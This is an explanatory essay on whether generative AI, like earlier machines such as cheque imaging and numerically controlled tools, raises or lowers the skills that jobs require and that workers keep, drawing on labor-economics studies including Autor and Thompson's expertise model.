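# Does Generative AI Raise or Lower Workers' Skills? How the Way It Is Deployed Shapes the Answer

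## What does it mean to say that AI raises or lowers workers' skills?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, computer code, images and other content, and uses them to produce new content. People use it at work to answer customers, write reports, program and prepare legal documents. Social scientists have asked since around 1960 whether computers make workers more or less skilled, and the same question now applies to generative AI. They call a fall in skill deskilling and a rise upskilling.

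Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) write that AI chatbots have spread among workers faster than any previous technology, yet forecasts of their effect on the labour market still range from dramatic displacement within a few years to modest changes over a decade. Much of the disagreement about skills concerns facts, but some arises only because writers use "deskilling" for several different changes.

### Three changes under one name

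A job can require less skill than it did, a worker can lose skill, and a firm can shift to a less skilled workforce. These changes often happen together, but they don't have to.

Green (2011), in *What is Skill?*, separates the skill a person has from "job skill", the skill a job requires, and notes that the two can stay mismatched for a long time. A trained engineer who drives a taxi keeps their engineering skill, at least at first, though the job requires none. A job's skill requirement is the minimum knowledge an employer demands of someone hired to do it. Worker skill is what a person can do without AI, rather than what they produce with it.

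Average skill can also change because the mix of people changes. Suppose an accounting office has eight juniors and two partners, and four juniors leave without being replaced. The partners go from a fifth of the staff to a third, so the average skill in the office rises, even though nobody has learned anything and the juniors' job may require the same skills as before. *Deciphering Prometheus*, a review of research on how the skill level of work changes over time, calls for measuring shifts in the content of jobs separately from shifts in their composition. In the older research it covers, aggregate studies suggested little net change, while case studies showed skill levels rising or falling sharply in particular sectors.

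Writers on AI switch freely between these meanings. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, first define deskilling as a fall in the skill that the remaining human work requires. A page later, they use it to mean the replacement of skilled workers by less skilled ones, or a loss of chances for the same workers to use their skills. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, use "upskilling" and "deskilling" more strictly, only for changes in the knowledge that a firm requires at entry level, and they warn that the firm's demand for senior experts can move the opposite way at the same time. In the Digital Skills & Jobs Platform's *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?* (2026), the consultant Joseph Antoun calls deskilling versus upskilling a "false binary", since both happen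 at once. That is probably true, but it is hard to apply without knowing whose skill, or which job's requirement, has risen or fallen.

### One support agent, three answers

In late 2020, a large American company that sells business software began giving an AI assistant to the agents who answered its customers' technical questions by chat. Most of these agents worked in the Philippines. A typical conversation lasted about forty minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong. The assistant's maker had taken an early GPT model and trained it further on the company's own chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. The assistant followed the conversation and suggested replies and links to documentation, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied the rollout in *Generative AI at Work*, using data on 5,172 agents.

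New support agents without the AI assistant resolved about 1.8 chats an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months. The assistant raised output by 15% across all agents and by about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. These figures measure the output of agent and assistant together. The study avoids the phrase "learning curve" because the numbers alone cannot show whether an agent has learned or is following the assistant's suggestions.

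If workers with two months on the job and the assistant perform as well as workers with more than six months and no assistant, the company could reasonably lower its requirements for new hires. Crowston and Bolici read the study this way and classify it as deskilling, since a worker needs less skill to perform well. They add that firms may be tempted to hire less skilled people or spend less on training. Whether this company did either is unknown, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe wages, total demand for labour or the skills of the people hired. The lower requirement is therefore only a reasonable inference from their results.

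The agent's own skill is a separate matter, and the study got some evidence about it when the AI system occasionally broke down and agents had to work without suggestions. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month handled chats during these outages not much faster than before they had it, but after three months they were faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who often didn't follow them. This looks like learning, but the evidence is thin because outages were rare and did not happen at random, and the data on individual chats showed only how long each one took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

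It can go the other way. Crowston and Bolici recount a case, from research by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of a company whose accountants had relied on heavily automated software and could no longer carry out one accounting process without it. The company found this out when it replaced the software. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, some told of using ChatGPT to pick up new skills on the job, while another said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." (Interviews record what people believe about their abilities, which may differ from the abilities.)

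AI can both raise and lower one person's skill at the same task. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for deciding which tasks to hand to AI, outlines how this might happen. A learner who knows a little completes a task with the AI's help and learns from doing so. Once she knows the task well, she prefers to delegate it, stops practising, and slips back towards where she started. Over the long run, she may alternate between knowing the task well and knowing only a little. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it suggests that the result of a skill test can depend on when she takes it.

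Brynjolfsson and colleagues can report learning and Crowston and Bolici can report deskilling from the same chats without contradicting each other. Learning here refers to a change in the agent, while deskilling refers to a change in the job.

### Why a lower requirement is not simply bad

Deskilling may well be a loss for workers who spent years acquiring the skill, but it also opens jobs to people who could not get them before. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, points out that roughly two-thirds of Americans have no four-year degree, so dropping that requirement from a job advertisement makes the job available to most of the country. Xu and colleagues also describe lower entry requirements as broader access to knowledge work.

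An experiment by Campero and colleagues, which Crowston and Bolici summarise, can be read as showing that AI lowers workers' skills or that it raises them. Professional programmers and fifty people who could not program each had to reproduce a web page. With an AI system to write the code, 95% of the non-programmers finished, in about the same time as the professionals. Campero and colleagues called this a form of deskilling for programmers, because less skilled people could now do their work for less pay. But the AI system also let non-programmers do work they could not do before.

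Opening a job to less skilled workers helps them only if the job still exists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more novices, or might invest in stronger AI and do without them. The effect on pay is a separate question, since more people compete for a job that more people can do.

### How researchers measure skill

Researchers can't observe skill directly, so they use proxies. The most common, according to Findlay (2019) in *Skills and the social value of work*, are education, qualifications and occupation. Years of schooling are easy to count, but they don't measure what a person has learned or forgotten since, or whether the job uses what that person knows.

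It helps to measure skill by asking about the job instead of the person. *Vertical differentiation of work tasks* defends this approach, arguing that questions about how much schooling a job requires and how long a newcomer takes to learn it have good measurement properties. These questions are weaker measures of learning after that initial period, which matters when AI tools change every few months. Green is more skeptical and calls such figures "quite loose proxies" for a fuzzy concept. Spenner (1990), in *Skill*, found an emerging consensus that skill has two dimensions, the complexity of the work and the worker's control over it. An AI tool could leave a job's schooling requirement unchanged but take away most of the worker's say in how to do it.

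Job advertisements are attractive as evidence because there are millions of them and they show directly what employers ask for, but employers ask for more when they can get more. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020), in *Upskilling*, found that education and experience requirements in American online postings rose during the Great Recession, and rose most in the states and occupations where the supply of available workers grew most. The pattern held even within the same firm and job title. They also used troop withdrawals, which sent people back into the civilian labour market for reasons unrelated to local employers. In the 2015 working-paper version, they attributed roughly 30% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010 to the larger number of people looking for work. This is a problem for research on AI because, if firms hire fewer beginners for any reason and more people compete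 for each job, posted requirements could rise even though the work has not changed.

Wages are also a flawed measure of skill, because they reflect bargaining power and custom as well. Green gives the example of British print workers, who kept their skilled status and high pay long after technology that could replace their old machines became available. Conversely, employers have treated work done mostly by women as low-skilled, paid it badly, and then taken the bad pay as a sign of low skill.

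The most direct way to measure workers' skill is to see how well they work without AI, either in a researcher's test or during an outage. Their results need to be compared with those of people who never had the AI, since most people improve at a job anyway. Such a test also leaves out abilities that exist only because of AI. Crowston and Bolici list writing good prompts and evaluating and editing the output, and the recruiter study counts deciding when to delegate as a professional skill in itself. A worker could do worse on the old task alone but have become quite good at catching an AI's mistakes.

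Performance with AI is a poor measure of workers' skills and can make them look higher or lower than they are. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, which gave a random selection of its customer-service agents an assistant that drafts a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of a chat. Weaker agents' performance improved most, while the top fifth received lower customer ratings and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Nothing in these results suggests that the top agents knew less than before. Agents handle several chats at once, and when the top agents used the assistant in a chat, they stayed away from that chat for longer and replied more slowly. Ni, Wang and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted their routine. They doubt that the top agents relied on it too much,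 because those agents used it less than their colleagues did.

### The claim about deployment

Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Reconciling an account and drafting a letter are both tasks. Most jobs bundle many tasks, and a machine rarely affects them all in the same way. In Autor's example, airport machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats, while computers helped gate agents find alternative flights for passengers and issue new tickets.

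The boarding-pass machine is a case of automation, in which the technology carries out a task itself and a person at most checks the result. Finding flights is a case of augmentation, in which a person carries out the task with the technology's help. One service can contain both. At Alibaba, a chatbot deals with the customer first, and if it fails, a human agent takes over. Some of these agents have AI drafts to work from. Definitions of augmentation vary a little. In *Tasks at Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024) say that technology augments workers when it makes them more productive in tasks they already do. Xu and colleagues use a stronger definition, in which AI lets people solve problems that were beyond them.

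Adoption intensity is how widely or how often people use AI, whatever they use it for. At the software company, for example, the share of a team's agents who had the assistant rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021, and agents who had it followed 38% of its suggestions on average.

Deployment design is the choice of which tasks the AI does, in which mode (automation or augmentation), at which level of the organisation, and who checks its output. Xu and colleagues distinguish the worker level, where junior staff carry out the work, from the expert level, where senior staff deal with the problems that juniors bring them. A coding agent that writes a program for a developer to check automates work at the worker level, while design software that lets an untrained person make a decent poster augments it. At the expert level, Lilli, a system at the consulting firm McKinsey,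 answers junior consultants' questions so that fewer reach senior staff, and other tools help the partners themselves find what the firm already knows. The categories blur in practice. For example, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot automates when it writes whole blocks of code and augments when it offers suggestions to someone who is typing.

Suppose two companies put AI into every customer chat. In one, the AI drafts replies and a person decides what to send. In the other, the AI answers customers by itself, and a small staff checks its answers for errors and takes over when it fails. Both companies would get the same score on a survey of how much they use AI, but the first can hire someone who relies on the draft, while the second needs someone who can recognise when a confident answer about payroll tax is wrong.

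Using a formal model of a firm, Xu and colleagues argue that the same generative AI technology can raise or lower the skill requirement, depending on how and where the firm deploys it. They conclude that its consequences for organisations "depend on deployment design rather than adoption intensity alone". The word "alone" leaves room for intensity to matter too, since an unused tool changes nothing and heavier use may well enlarge whatever effect the design has. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that labour-market consequences depend less on the rate of adoption than on the manner of deployment. That claim ranks two causes, so supporting it would require data on both.

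Under the paper's definition, the claim also concerns only the skills required at entry. The paper's model does not address whether design matters in the same way for what workers learn or forget, and testing that would require evidence from people working without the AI. To test the claim about entry requirements, researchers could compare workplaces that use AI about equally but deploy it differently. If hiring standards at these workplaces moved in the same direction and by the same amount, that would be evidence against the claim.

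## Did earlier machines make work more skilled or less?

Earlier machines made some work more skilled and some less, sometimes in the same building. Researchers have compared workplaces that installed the same equipment but organised the work around it differently. A test of AI deployment would need a similar comparison. Several broader theories about whether machines generally raise or lower skill came before these studies.

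### Bright and Braverman

James Bright of Harvard Business School studied thirteen highly automated American plants for *Automation and Management* (1958). He found that mechanisation raised the skill operators needed only up to a point, though many people had expected automatic machinery to require more skilled operators. Bright ranked machines by level of mechanisation, from hand tools to machines that correct their own errors or anticipate what needs doing. Operators needed more skill when powered machines replaced hand tools, because somebody still had to set and steer the machines. As the controls became automatic, operators had less to do and needed less skill.

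Harry Braverman, a Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, reprinted passages from Bright in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) but gave managers a much larger role. In his account, a craft worker both plans the work and does it. A manager who depends on such a worker has to pay well and can't easily dictate the pace. So managers study the craft, move the planning into an office, and leave the worker with simple steps that almost anyone can learn. Machines make this easier because engineers can build the plan into them. The model for this approach was scientific management, a movement to study jobs and prescribe the best way to do them. Braverman described its subject as "the adaptation of labor to the needs of capital".

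The theory predicts a long decline in the skill that most jobs require, in offices as well as factories, while a small number of planners gain. As the management professor Peter Cappelli explains in a 1996 review, Braverman thought the growth of white-collar work fit this prediction, because he saw the new office jobs as a sign that managers had taken the thinking out of production work.

Studies of large numbers of jobs have mostly failed to find this decline. Cappelli's own study of 56,000 production workers found that the demands of their jobs rose over eight years, as measured by a consulting firm's job-evaluation points. Some of the rise seems to have come from employers cutting quality-control and housekeeping jobs and handing those tasks to everyone else. (Whether sweeping up makes a job more skilled is debatable.)

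Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, used the 1980 US census to compare manufacturing industries that had a lot of equipment per worker with those that had little. Work in the mechanised industries was more demanding in some respects and less in others. When Adler and Borys weighted each characteristic of the work by how much it added to pay, the mechanised industries scored slightly higher. The study compares industries at a single date and uses wages to define skill, so it is weak evidence about how introducing a machine changes the skill a job requires. Still, the result does not fit well with the claim that mechanisation generally lowers skill.

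Adler and Borys also object to the reasoning on both sides. Braverman assumed, without testing it, that a job's complexity and the worker's control over it fall together. Bright rated many separate skills but had no way to combine them, so he could not say whether the work as a whole had become more or less skilled. Other writers, including the sociologist Robert Blauner, proposed the reverse of Bright's curve, with skill falling early in mechanisation and rising later.

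### Zuboff's second use for a computer

Shoshana Zuboff argued in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) that computers can automate work, as earlier machines did, but can also "informate" it, which earlier machines could not. A computer records what happens in the process it runs, and workers can use that information to understand and improve the process.

Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, recount Zuboff's case of a paper mill. After automation, production workers could control more than the single functions they had handled before. Their jobs required more skill, and they took on some of their managers' work.

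Zuboff predicted that skill requirements would rise if managers let workers see the information and act on it, but that a firm that used the computer only to replace or supervise people would get automation alone. A case study can show that the better outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. Zuboff also recognised that software builds in assumptions about how to do the work, so formal rules can replace a worker's discretion. Crowston and Bolici cite Holm and Lorenz's later finding that workers who take orders from a computer have less autonomy and tighter constraints on their pace, which is evidence that informating does not happen by default.

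### Skill-biased and routine-biased change

Economists approached the question by studying wages. From about 1980, the pay gap between educated workers and everyone else in the United States widened while computers spread through offices and factories. The theory of skill-biased technical change holds that computers raise the productivity of highly educated workers more than that of other workers, so employers want relatively more of them. If so, education requirements and pay gaps should rise wherever computers spread.

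There is a good deal of evidence that technology use and higher wages go together. Cappelli cites Krueger's finding that people who used computers at work earned 10 to 15% more than comparable people who did not. But Mishel and Bernstein objected that this link does not explain why the wage gap widened in the 1980s. Technology would have had to spread faster than before to cause that, and the pace of change may even have slowed. The theory is also too general to explain what happens in particular jobs. In Cappelli's examples, word processors deskilled typists, while cash machines upskilled bank tellers.

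Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, start from the tasks workers do instead of their education. Conventional software can carry out a task only if a programmer can describe it completely as a series of if-then instructions. Many filing and bookkeeping tasks fit that description. Settling a dispute and mopping a floor don't, because people can't say exactly how they do them. Computers should therefore replace clerks, help lawyers and managers find information faster, and have little effect on cleaners.

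Economists call this routine-biased technical change. It differs from skill-biased technical change mainly in its prediction for the least educated, whose manual work is often safe. It predicts losses for mid-skilled workers instead. Consistent with this, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) found in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* that computer-controlled machine tools replaced mid-skilled workers. Industrial robots fit the prediction less well, since by the same account they mostly affected the lowest-skilled.

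The range of tasks that count as "routine" has also grown. Autor and colleagues listed steering a vehicle through traffic among the tasks that were hard to automate, and driverless taxis now do it. They noted one exception to their claim that machines need written rules, the neural networks that some firms used to find patterns in data. Generative AI is also a neural network, so machines can now do tasks that no one has written rules for.

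A further gap, which Autor and colleagues acknowledge, concerns the tasks that people keep. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, had already observed that automation sometimes wipes out a job but more often removes part of several jobs, and that employers can then combine the remainders into new ones. The routine-task theory makes no strong prediction about how they will do this. (Which part the machine removes matters as well, as accounting and inventory clerks later found.)

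### Cheque imaging on two floors of a bank

Autor and colleagues studied what happened to the remaining work at one of the twenty largest American banks, which they call Cabot Bank. They interviewed managers and workers over about fifteen months, observed the work, and obtained the bank's figures on productivity and pay.

The bank processed 2.8 million cheques a day. A paper cheque can be in only one place at a time, so employees spent much of their day moving cheques around or looking for them. In 1994 the bank introduced a camera that photographed each cheque on its way through the sorting machine. Any authorised employee could then open the image on a computer. The bank also bought software to read the amounts, and by 1999 the software succeeded with about 57% of the cheques.

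The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before imaging, a proof machine operator took a bundle of cheques, removed the staples, typed in the amounts, checked the total against the deposit slip and tracked down any error. The bank reorganised this work according to a template from the equipment vendor. The computer took over the legible amounts, and the bank split the rest into three jobs:

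| Job after imaging | Main task | Hourly pay in 1998 | Workers per million cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check preparer | Remove staples, face cheques the same way | $9.51 | 16 |
| Keyer | Type amounts the software could not read | $10 plus bonus | 15 |
| Image balancer | Find out why a deposit does not add up | $11.00 | 22 |

Proof machine operators had earned $10.03 in 1998 dollars, and the bank had needed 67 of them per million cheques. Most adults could do the preparer's job with no training, so the skill requirement clearly fell for roughly three in ten of the remaining posts. Image balancers, however, had to solve the same problems as before and also use a computer, so the bank gave them 36 hours of classes and two weeks of support. The best keyers earned $13.50 with bonuses, because few people can type amounts that fast and accurately.

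"Deskilling" therefore describes only part of what happened downstairs, because all three jobs became narrower but not all became easier. The department's average education rose because the computers replaced high-school graduates while the managers stayed.

Upstairs, clerks handled the exceptions, which made up about 3% of cheques and included overdrafts, stop-payment orders and large cheques whose signatures needed verifying. Their jobs had been narrow to begin with. Each clerk dealt with one type of exception and passed anything difficult to someone with more authority. One manager recalled that people "checked their brains at the door". If a customer stopped payment on a large cheque that also overdrew the account, three clerks might each search for the same piece of paper, and the bank might wrongly charge two fees.

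The vice-president in charge wanted fewer people doing more interesting work. His managers asked the clerks what annoyed them, and the clerks proposed dividing the work by customer account, so that one person would handle every exception on an account. Each clerk needed 80 hours of training for this. The bank also began asking job candidates about problems they had solved, and for the first time it recruited college graduates into the department. According to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same economists, managers found that they could teach computer skills through training but that the ability to "see the whole picture" was hard to teach.

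Average pay upstairs rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour in 1998 dollars. In the longer account, the $10.64 figure leaves out the fifth of the staff in more independent or supervisory jobs, so the actual increase may have been smaller. The number of clerks needed to handle 65,000 exceptions a day also fell from 650 to 470, and high-school graduates had held almost all of the 180 lost jobs.

Two-thirds of that reduction came before the imaging system was running. The bank had reorganised the work while it was still done on paper, and found to its surprise that 530 people could do it. A study that compared only staffing before and after imaging would have credited the technology with the whole reduction. But the technology may have prompted the reorganisation, since managers might not have done it without the further savings they expected from imaging.

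The contrast between the floors is imperfect evidence for managerial choice, because the floors did different work. Autor and colleagues draw on a model by Lindbeck and Snower, in which managers combine tasks when doing one helps with another, and otherwise let people specialise. A clerk who has seen a stop-payment order can anticipate a mistaken overdraft charge, but removing staples doesn't help anyone work out why a deposit doesn't balance. Some other banks introduced imaging and kept their exceptions clerks specialised, which is better evidence, but the source for this is one Cabot manager, and nobody compared the results.

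### Who programs the machine tool?

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. A machinist guides a conventional one with cranks and levers and judges the cut by hand, ear and eye, according to an essay by historian David Noble, reposted as *noble machine design* (2019). A numerically controlled machine follows coded instructions instead. Engineers at MIT built the first one in the early 1950s, and microprocessors made the machines cheaper and more flexible from the mid-1970s.

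The same programmable machine tool can make a machinist's job more skilled or less, depending on who writes its instructions. If an engineer or a specialist programmer writes them in an office, the machinist may have little left to do but load the metal and watch. If the machinist writes them, the job still requires knowledge of metal and now requires programming too.

In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, Kelley (1990) asked what distinguishes workplaces that let blue-collar workers program machines from those that don't. The data came from a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at a random sample of plants in 21 manufacturing industries. Kelley and Brooks describe what appears to be the same survey in *External Learning Opportunities and the Diffusion of Process Innovations to Small Firms*. It got replies from 1,015 managers, a response rate of 50%, and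 follow-up calls to half of the nonrespondents found no sign of bias. The survey oversampled large plants because they are rare in these industries. About 57% of plants had no programmable machines, so the question of who should program them arose only in the rest.

Kelley tested four groups of factors together: technical and economic conditions, the firm's rules for jobs and promotion, its arrangements with labour, and its type of organisation. The technology and the product market alone did not determine who programmed the machines. Small plants in small firms tended to offer machinists the most opportunity, even after Kelley allowed for technical and economic conditions. This contradicted labour market segmentation theory, which generally predicts that the better jobs will be in large firms.

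In an earlier 1986 paper, Kelley reviewed case studies from several countries and found no overriding pattern of deskilling or upskilling. The differences seemed to depend on the form of the technology, industrial relations, how the plant had organised work before, and whether it had run into unexpected technical problems. Neither paper measures how good the machinists became at programming, only what their jobs allowed or required.

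The finding about small firms also helps with a dispute over Noble's book *Forces of Production*, which told the history of these machines largely through the aerospace industry. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company, agreed in an exchange of letters with Fallows in the *New York Review of Books* that aerospace firms had separated programming from metal cutting. But he pointed out that these firms owned fewer than 10% of the installed machines, and he thought workers in small job shops gained skill. Kuttner was not a neutral witness, but Kelley's survey supports him on where workers had opportunities to gain skill.

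Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, followed 57 machining jobs in the American machinery industry over 30 years as numerical control spread. Average skill fell by about 1% or did not change significantly, depending on the measure. This is evidence against a large general effect, but gains in some shops could have offset losses in others.

Boustan and colleagues looked at whole industries from 1970 to 2010 and found that those more exposed to computer-controlled tools cut production jobs. Demand in these industries fell for workers with a high-school education or less and rose for college graduates. This doesn't contradict Keefe, who looked only at machining jobs. Boustan and colleagues also cite plant-level research by Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, which found that firms with these tools asked more of newly hired machine operators.

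### How free were the managers?

Some changes in skill came from the machine itself, regardless of what managers wanted. Once Cabot had software that read cheques, it had little reason to pay people to type legible amounts. Numerical control likewise replaced the hand movements used in cutting. When the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) visited firms in the 1980s, it found that numerically controlled machines were less challenging to run than conventional ones, but that maintenance had become more challenging. Having machinists program the machines could make up for the less challenging work of running them, but it could not bring back the manual work of cutting.

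A machine's design also reflects earlier choices. In the 1940s and 1950s engineers had an alternative to numerical control called record-playback, in which a machinist made the first part by hand and the machine recorded the movements and repeated them. According to a reference article from EBSCO, this multiplied the value of a machinist's skill, which may be one reason managers were not fully satisfied with it. Numerical control started from a mathematical description of the part and needed the machinist less. By the time a factory manager bought a machine in 1970, someone else had already chosen between the two methods.

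Many economists reply that managers' freedom is mostly temporary. If one way of organising the work is cheaper or better, firms that use it will grow and others will copy them or close. Adler and Borys add that differences between plants do not refute this, because at any moment some firms have not yet caught up. Cost may also explain part of Kelley's result. A shop with six machinists may let them program because it can't keep a full-time programmer busy, although Kelley tried to account for such conditions in the model.

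Several of these pressures affected the bank. Sending images between desks cost almost nothing, so it became cheap to split up the downstairs work, and keying no longer had to happen in the same building. Another bank, SunTrust, began sending images from many sites to an efficient keying operation near Atlanta. However, regulation required banks to return paper cheques to the bank that issued them, which kept low-skilled workers employed in packing them. Autor and colleagues suspected that the market would eventually reward Cabot's broader jobs upstairs, but too little time had passed to tell whether one design was better or both could survive.

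Competitive pressure is not always strong, either. Boustan and colleagues report that the first numerically controlled machines were too expensive for most buyers, and that early sales went mainly to aircraft makers, who earned much of their revenue from government contracts that covered their costs and added a profit. Cheaper Japanese machines changed the market from the late 1960s. When Kelley surveyed American plants in 1986–87, almost thirty years after the first commercial machines, those that used them still differed over who should write the programs. Competition may have narrowed the choice by then, but it had not settled it, even over a period that could span most of a machinist's career.

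## When AI takes over part of a job, does the rest need more expertise or less?

In 1980, inventory clerks in the United States earned slightly more than accounting clerks. Over the next four decades, computers took over much of the routine work in both jobs, such as compiling inventories and recording transactions. By 2018, accounting clerks earned almost 50% more than inventory clerks, but there were far fewer accounting clerks than in 1980.

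| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

These inflation-adjusted figures come from Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), which attributes the difference to the tasks that remained in each job. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems that take training to understand, while inventory clerks mostly kept counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can learn quickly.

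Earlier theories imply that the two jobs should have fared alike. If the same skill earns the same return everywhere, a fall in demand for routine clerical skill should hurt both kinds of clerk. Under the routine-task theory, the effect depends on which tasks workers lose, and both lost similar ones. "Exposure" studies measure the share of a job's tasks that a machine could do, which was high for both.

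### The theory

Autor and Thompson rank all tasks on one scale of expertise. A worker can do any task at or below her level and none above it, so an accountant can file receipts but a filing clerk can't prepare accounts. Almost any adult can do the tasks at the bottom of the scale, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, without training.

A job combines tasks that require different levels of expertise, and each worker must do all the tasks that a machine doesn't. A worker who can't do one of them produces nothing of value in that job, so the hardest remaining task determines how much expertise the job requires.

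As in earlier theories, automating a task saves labour and makes workers more productive in their other tasks. It also means that no employer needs the expertise for that task any more.

Suppose a bookkeeper has five tasks, each needing a different level of expertise: filing receipts (level 1), entering transactions (2), reconciling the bank statement (3), preparing the monthly accounts (4) and deciding how to treat unusual transactions (5). Suppose also that 100 people might want the job, 20 at each level.

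| Task the software takes over | Levels that remain | Average | Highest | People who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Unusual transactions | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 40 |
| Filing receipts | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Monthly accounts | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2.75 | 5 | 20 |

If the software takes over the unusual transactions, twice as many people can do the job. Workers at level 4 leave worse-paid jobs for this one, which raises employment and lowers pay until the job no longer pays better than their alternatives.

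If the software takes over the filing, the same 20 people qualify as before. Each can spend a quarter of the day on each remaining task instead of a fifth, and so gets 25% more of that work done. Pay rises if customers buy enough extra bookkeeping when it becomes cheaper, as Autor and Thompson assume. Employment can't grow, because nobody new qualifies, so it falls relative to employment in jobs that have become easier to enter.

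In the theory, a change in expertise changes the supply of qualified workers, so pay and employment move in opposite directions in both cases. If machines had only reduced employers' demand for clerks, pay and employment should have fallen together.

When the software takes over the bookkeeper's filing, the average expertise of the remaining tasks rises, but the hardest task is the same, so the employer has no reason to demand more of a new hire. When it takes over the monthly accounts, the average falls, and again the requirement does not change. In the formal model, only the hardest task matters for entry to a job. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that they measure the average instead. Their results are therefore better evidence about the overall level of expertise in a job's work than about the expertise needed to enter it.

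In Autor and Thompson's formal model, a job that loses only its easier tasks keeps the same number of workers, and its employment falls only relative to other jobs. The model alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of half a million accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson mention one possible explanation, that each clerk became so productive that firms ran out of bookkeeping for them to do, but their model assumes that this doesn't happen.

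One job can also go through both phases. In the model, machines take over expert tasks in order, starting with the simpler ones. A job's pay rises as machines take over its easier parts. When they reach its hardest task, pay drops abruptly to what anyone can earn, and new workers enter. Workers whose pay has risen for years because of automation therefore can't safely assume that the next round will raise it too.

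### Measuring expertise with rare words

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson needed to score how much expertise thousands of tasks require. They based the score on the efficient coding hypothesis, an idea from neuroscience and linguistics that people choose words by trading brevity against the risk that the listener won't understand. An economist says "elasticity" to another economist but explains the concept at length to a stranger. Official job descriptions are for the general public, so a specialised word probably appears in them only when the writer couldn't easily avoid it.

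The score uses a guide to how often about 140,000 English words appear in educational reading. A word counts as more expert if it is rare and appears mainly in one subject. "Luminance", for example, is about a thousand times rarer than "color". "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts for less because it appears in law, medicine and literature. A task's score is the average over the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

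The method makes some odd mistakes. Rare words raise a task's score, and "mop" is rare in textbooks, so Autor and Thompson corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. Even after this correction, putting pass or fail stickers on inspected cars scores 2.4 standard deviations above the average occupation. Devising physical tests for materials, a physicist's task, scores low because the description uses ordinary words. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much.

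On average across many occupations, though, higher expertise scores do go with higher pay. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. The link weakened but remained clear when Autor and Thompson compared occupations whose workers had similar education.

Autor and Thompson then had to work out which tasks had disappeared. The US Labor Department described tasks in its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1977 and in the O*NET database in 2018, but it almost never used the same words for the same task. So they used a language model to convert each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for descriptions with similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough match in 2018, and as removed if it didn't. A 2018 task with no match in 1977 counted as added. They chose the cut-off for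 a match after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

For file clerks, punching data onto cards disappeared and entering data into a computer was new. (Whether that is a new task or an old one with a new machine is debatable.)

### What happened in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018, across 303 occupations that cover nearly all civilian work in the United States. They separated the effect of a change in expertise from the effect of a change in the number of tasks:

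| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | up 1.8% | down 5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | up 3.3% | up 14% |

The theory predicts the opposite signs in the first row. Adding tasks to a job works much like a rise in demand for it, while raising the expertise it requires works much like a fall in the number of people who can do it. The two kinds of change were only weakly related, so counting the tasks a machine takes from a job would be a poor way to tell whether the remaining work is harder. This supports part of the claim about deployment design, since which tasks the machine does matters separately from how many.

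The pay result also holds for removed and added tasks separately. Pay rose in occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones, and fell in those that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones. The evidence on employment comes mostly from removed tasks, and the estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to draw much of a conclusion from.

The effects are modest. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for less than 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2% of the differences in employment growth. Clerical work gained more expertise than any other broad group, but only about 0.12 of a standard deviation over the whole period, which would add about 2% to pay at the estimated rate. Individual occupations changed more than these group averages, but the two kinds of clerk are striking examples and probably not typical.

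Higher average pay also doesn't prove that the same workers earned more, since the mix of workers may have changed. Autor and Thompson found signs of both effects, but their data were too imprecise to measure how much each contributed.

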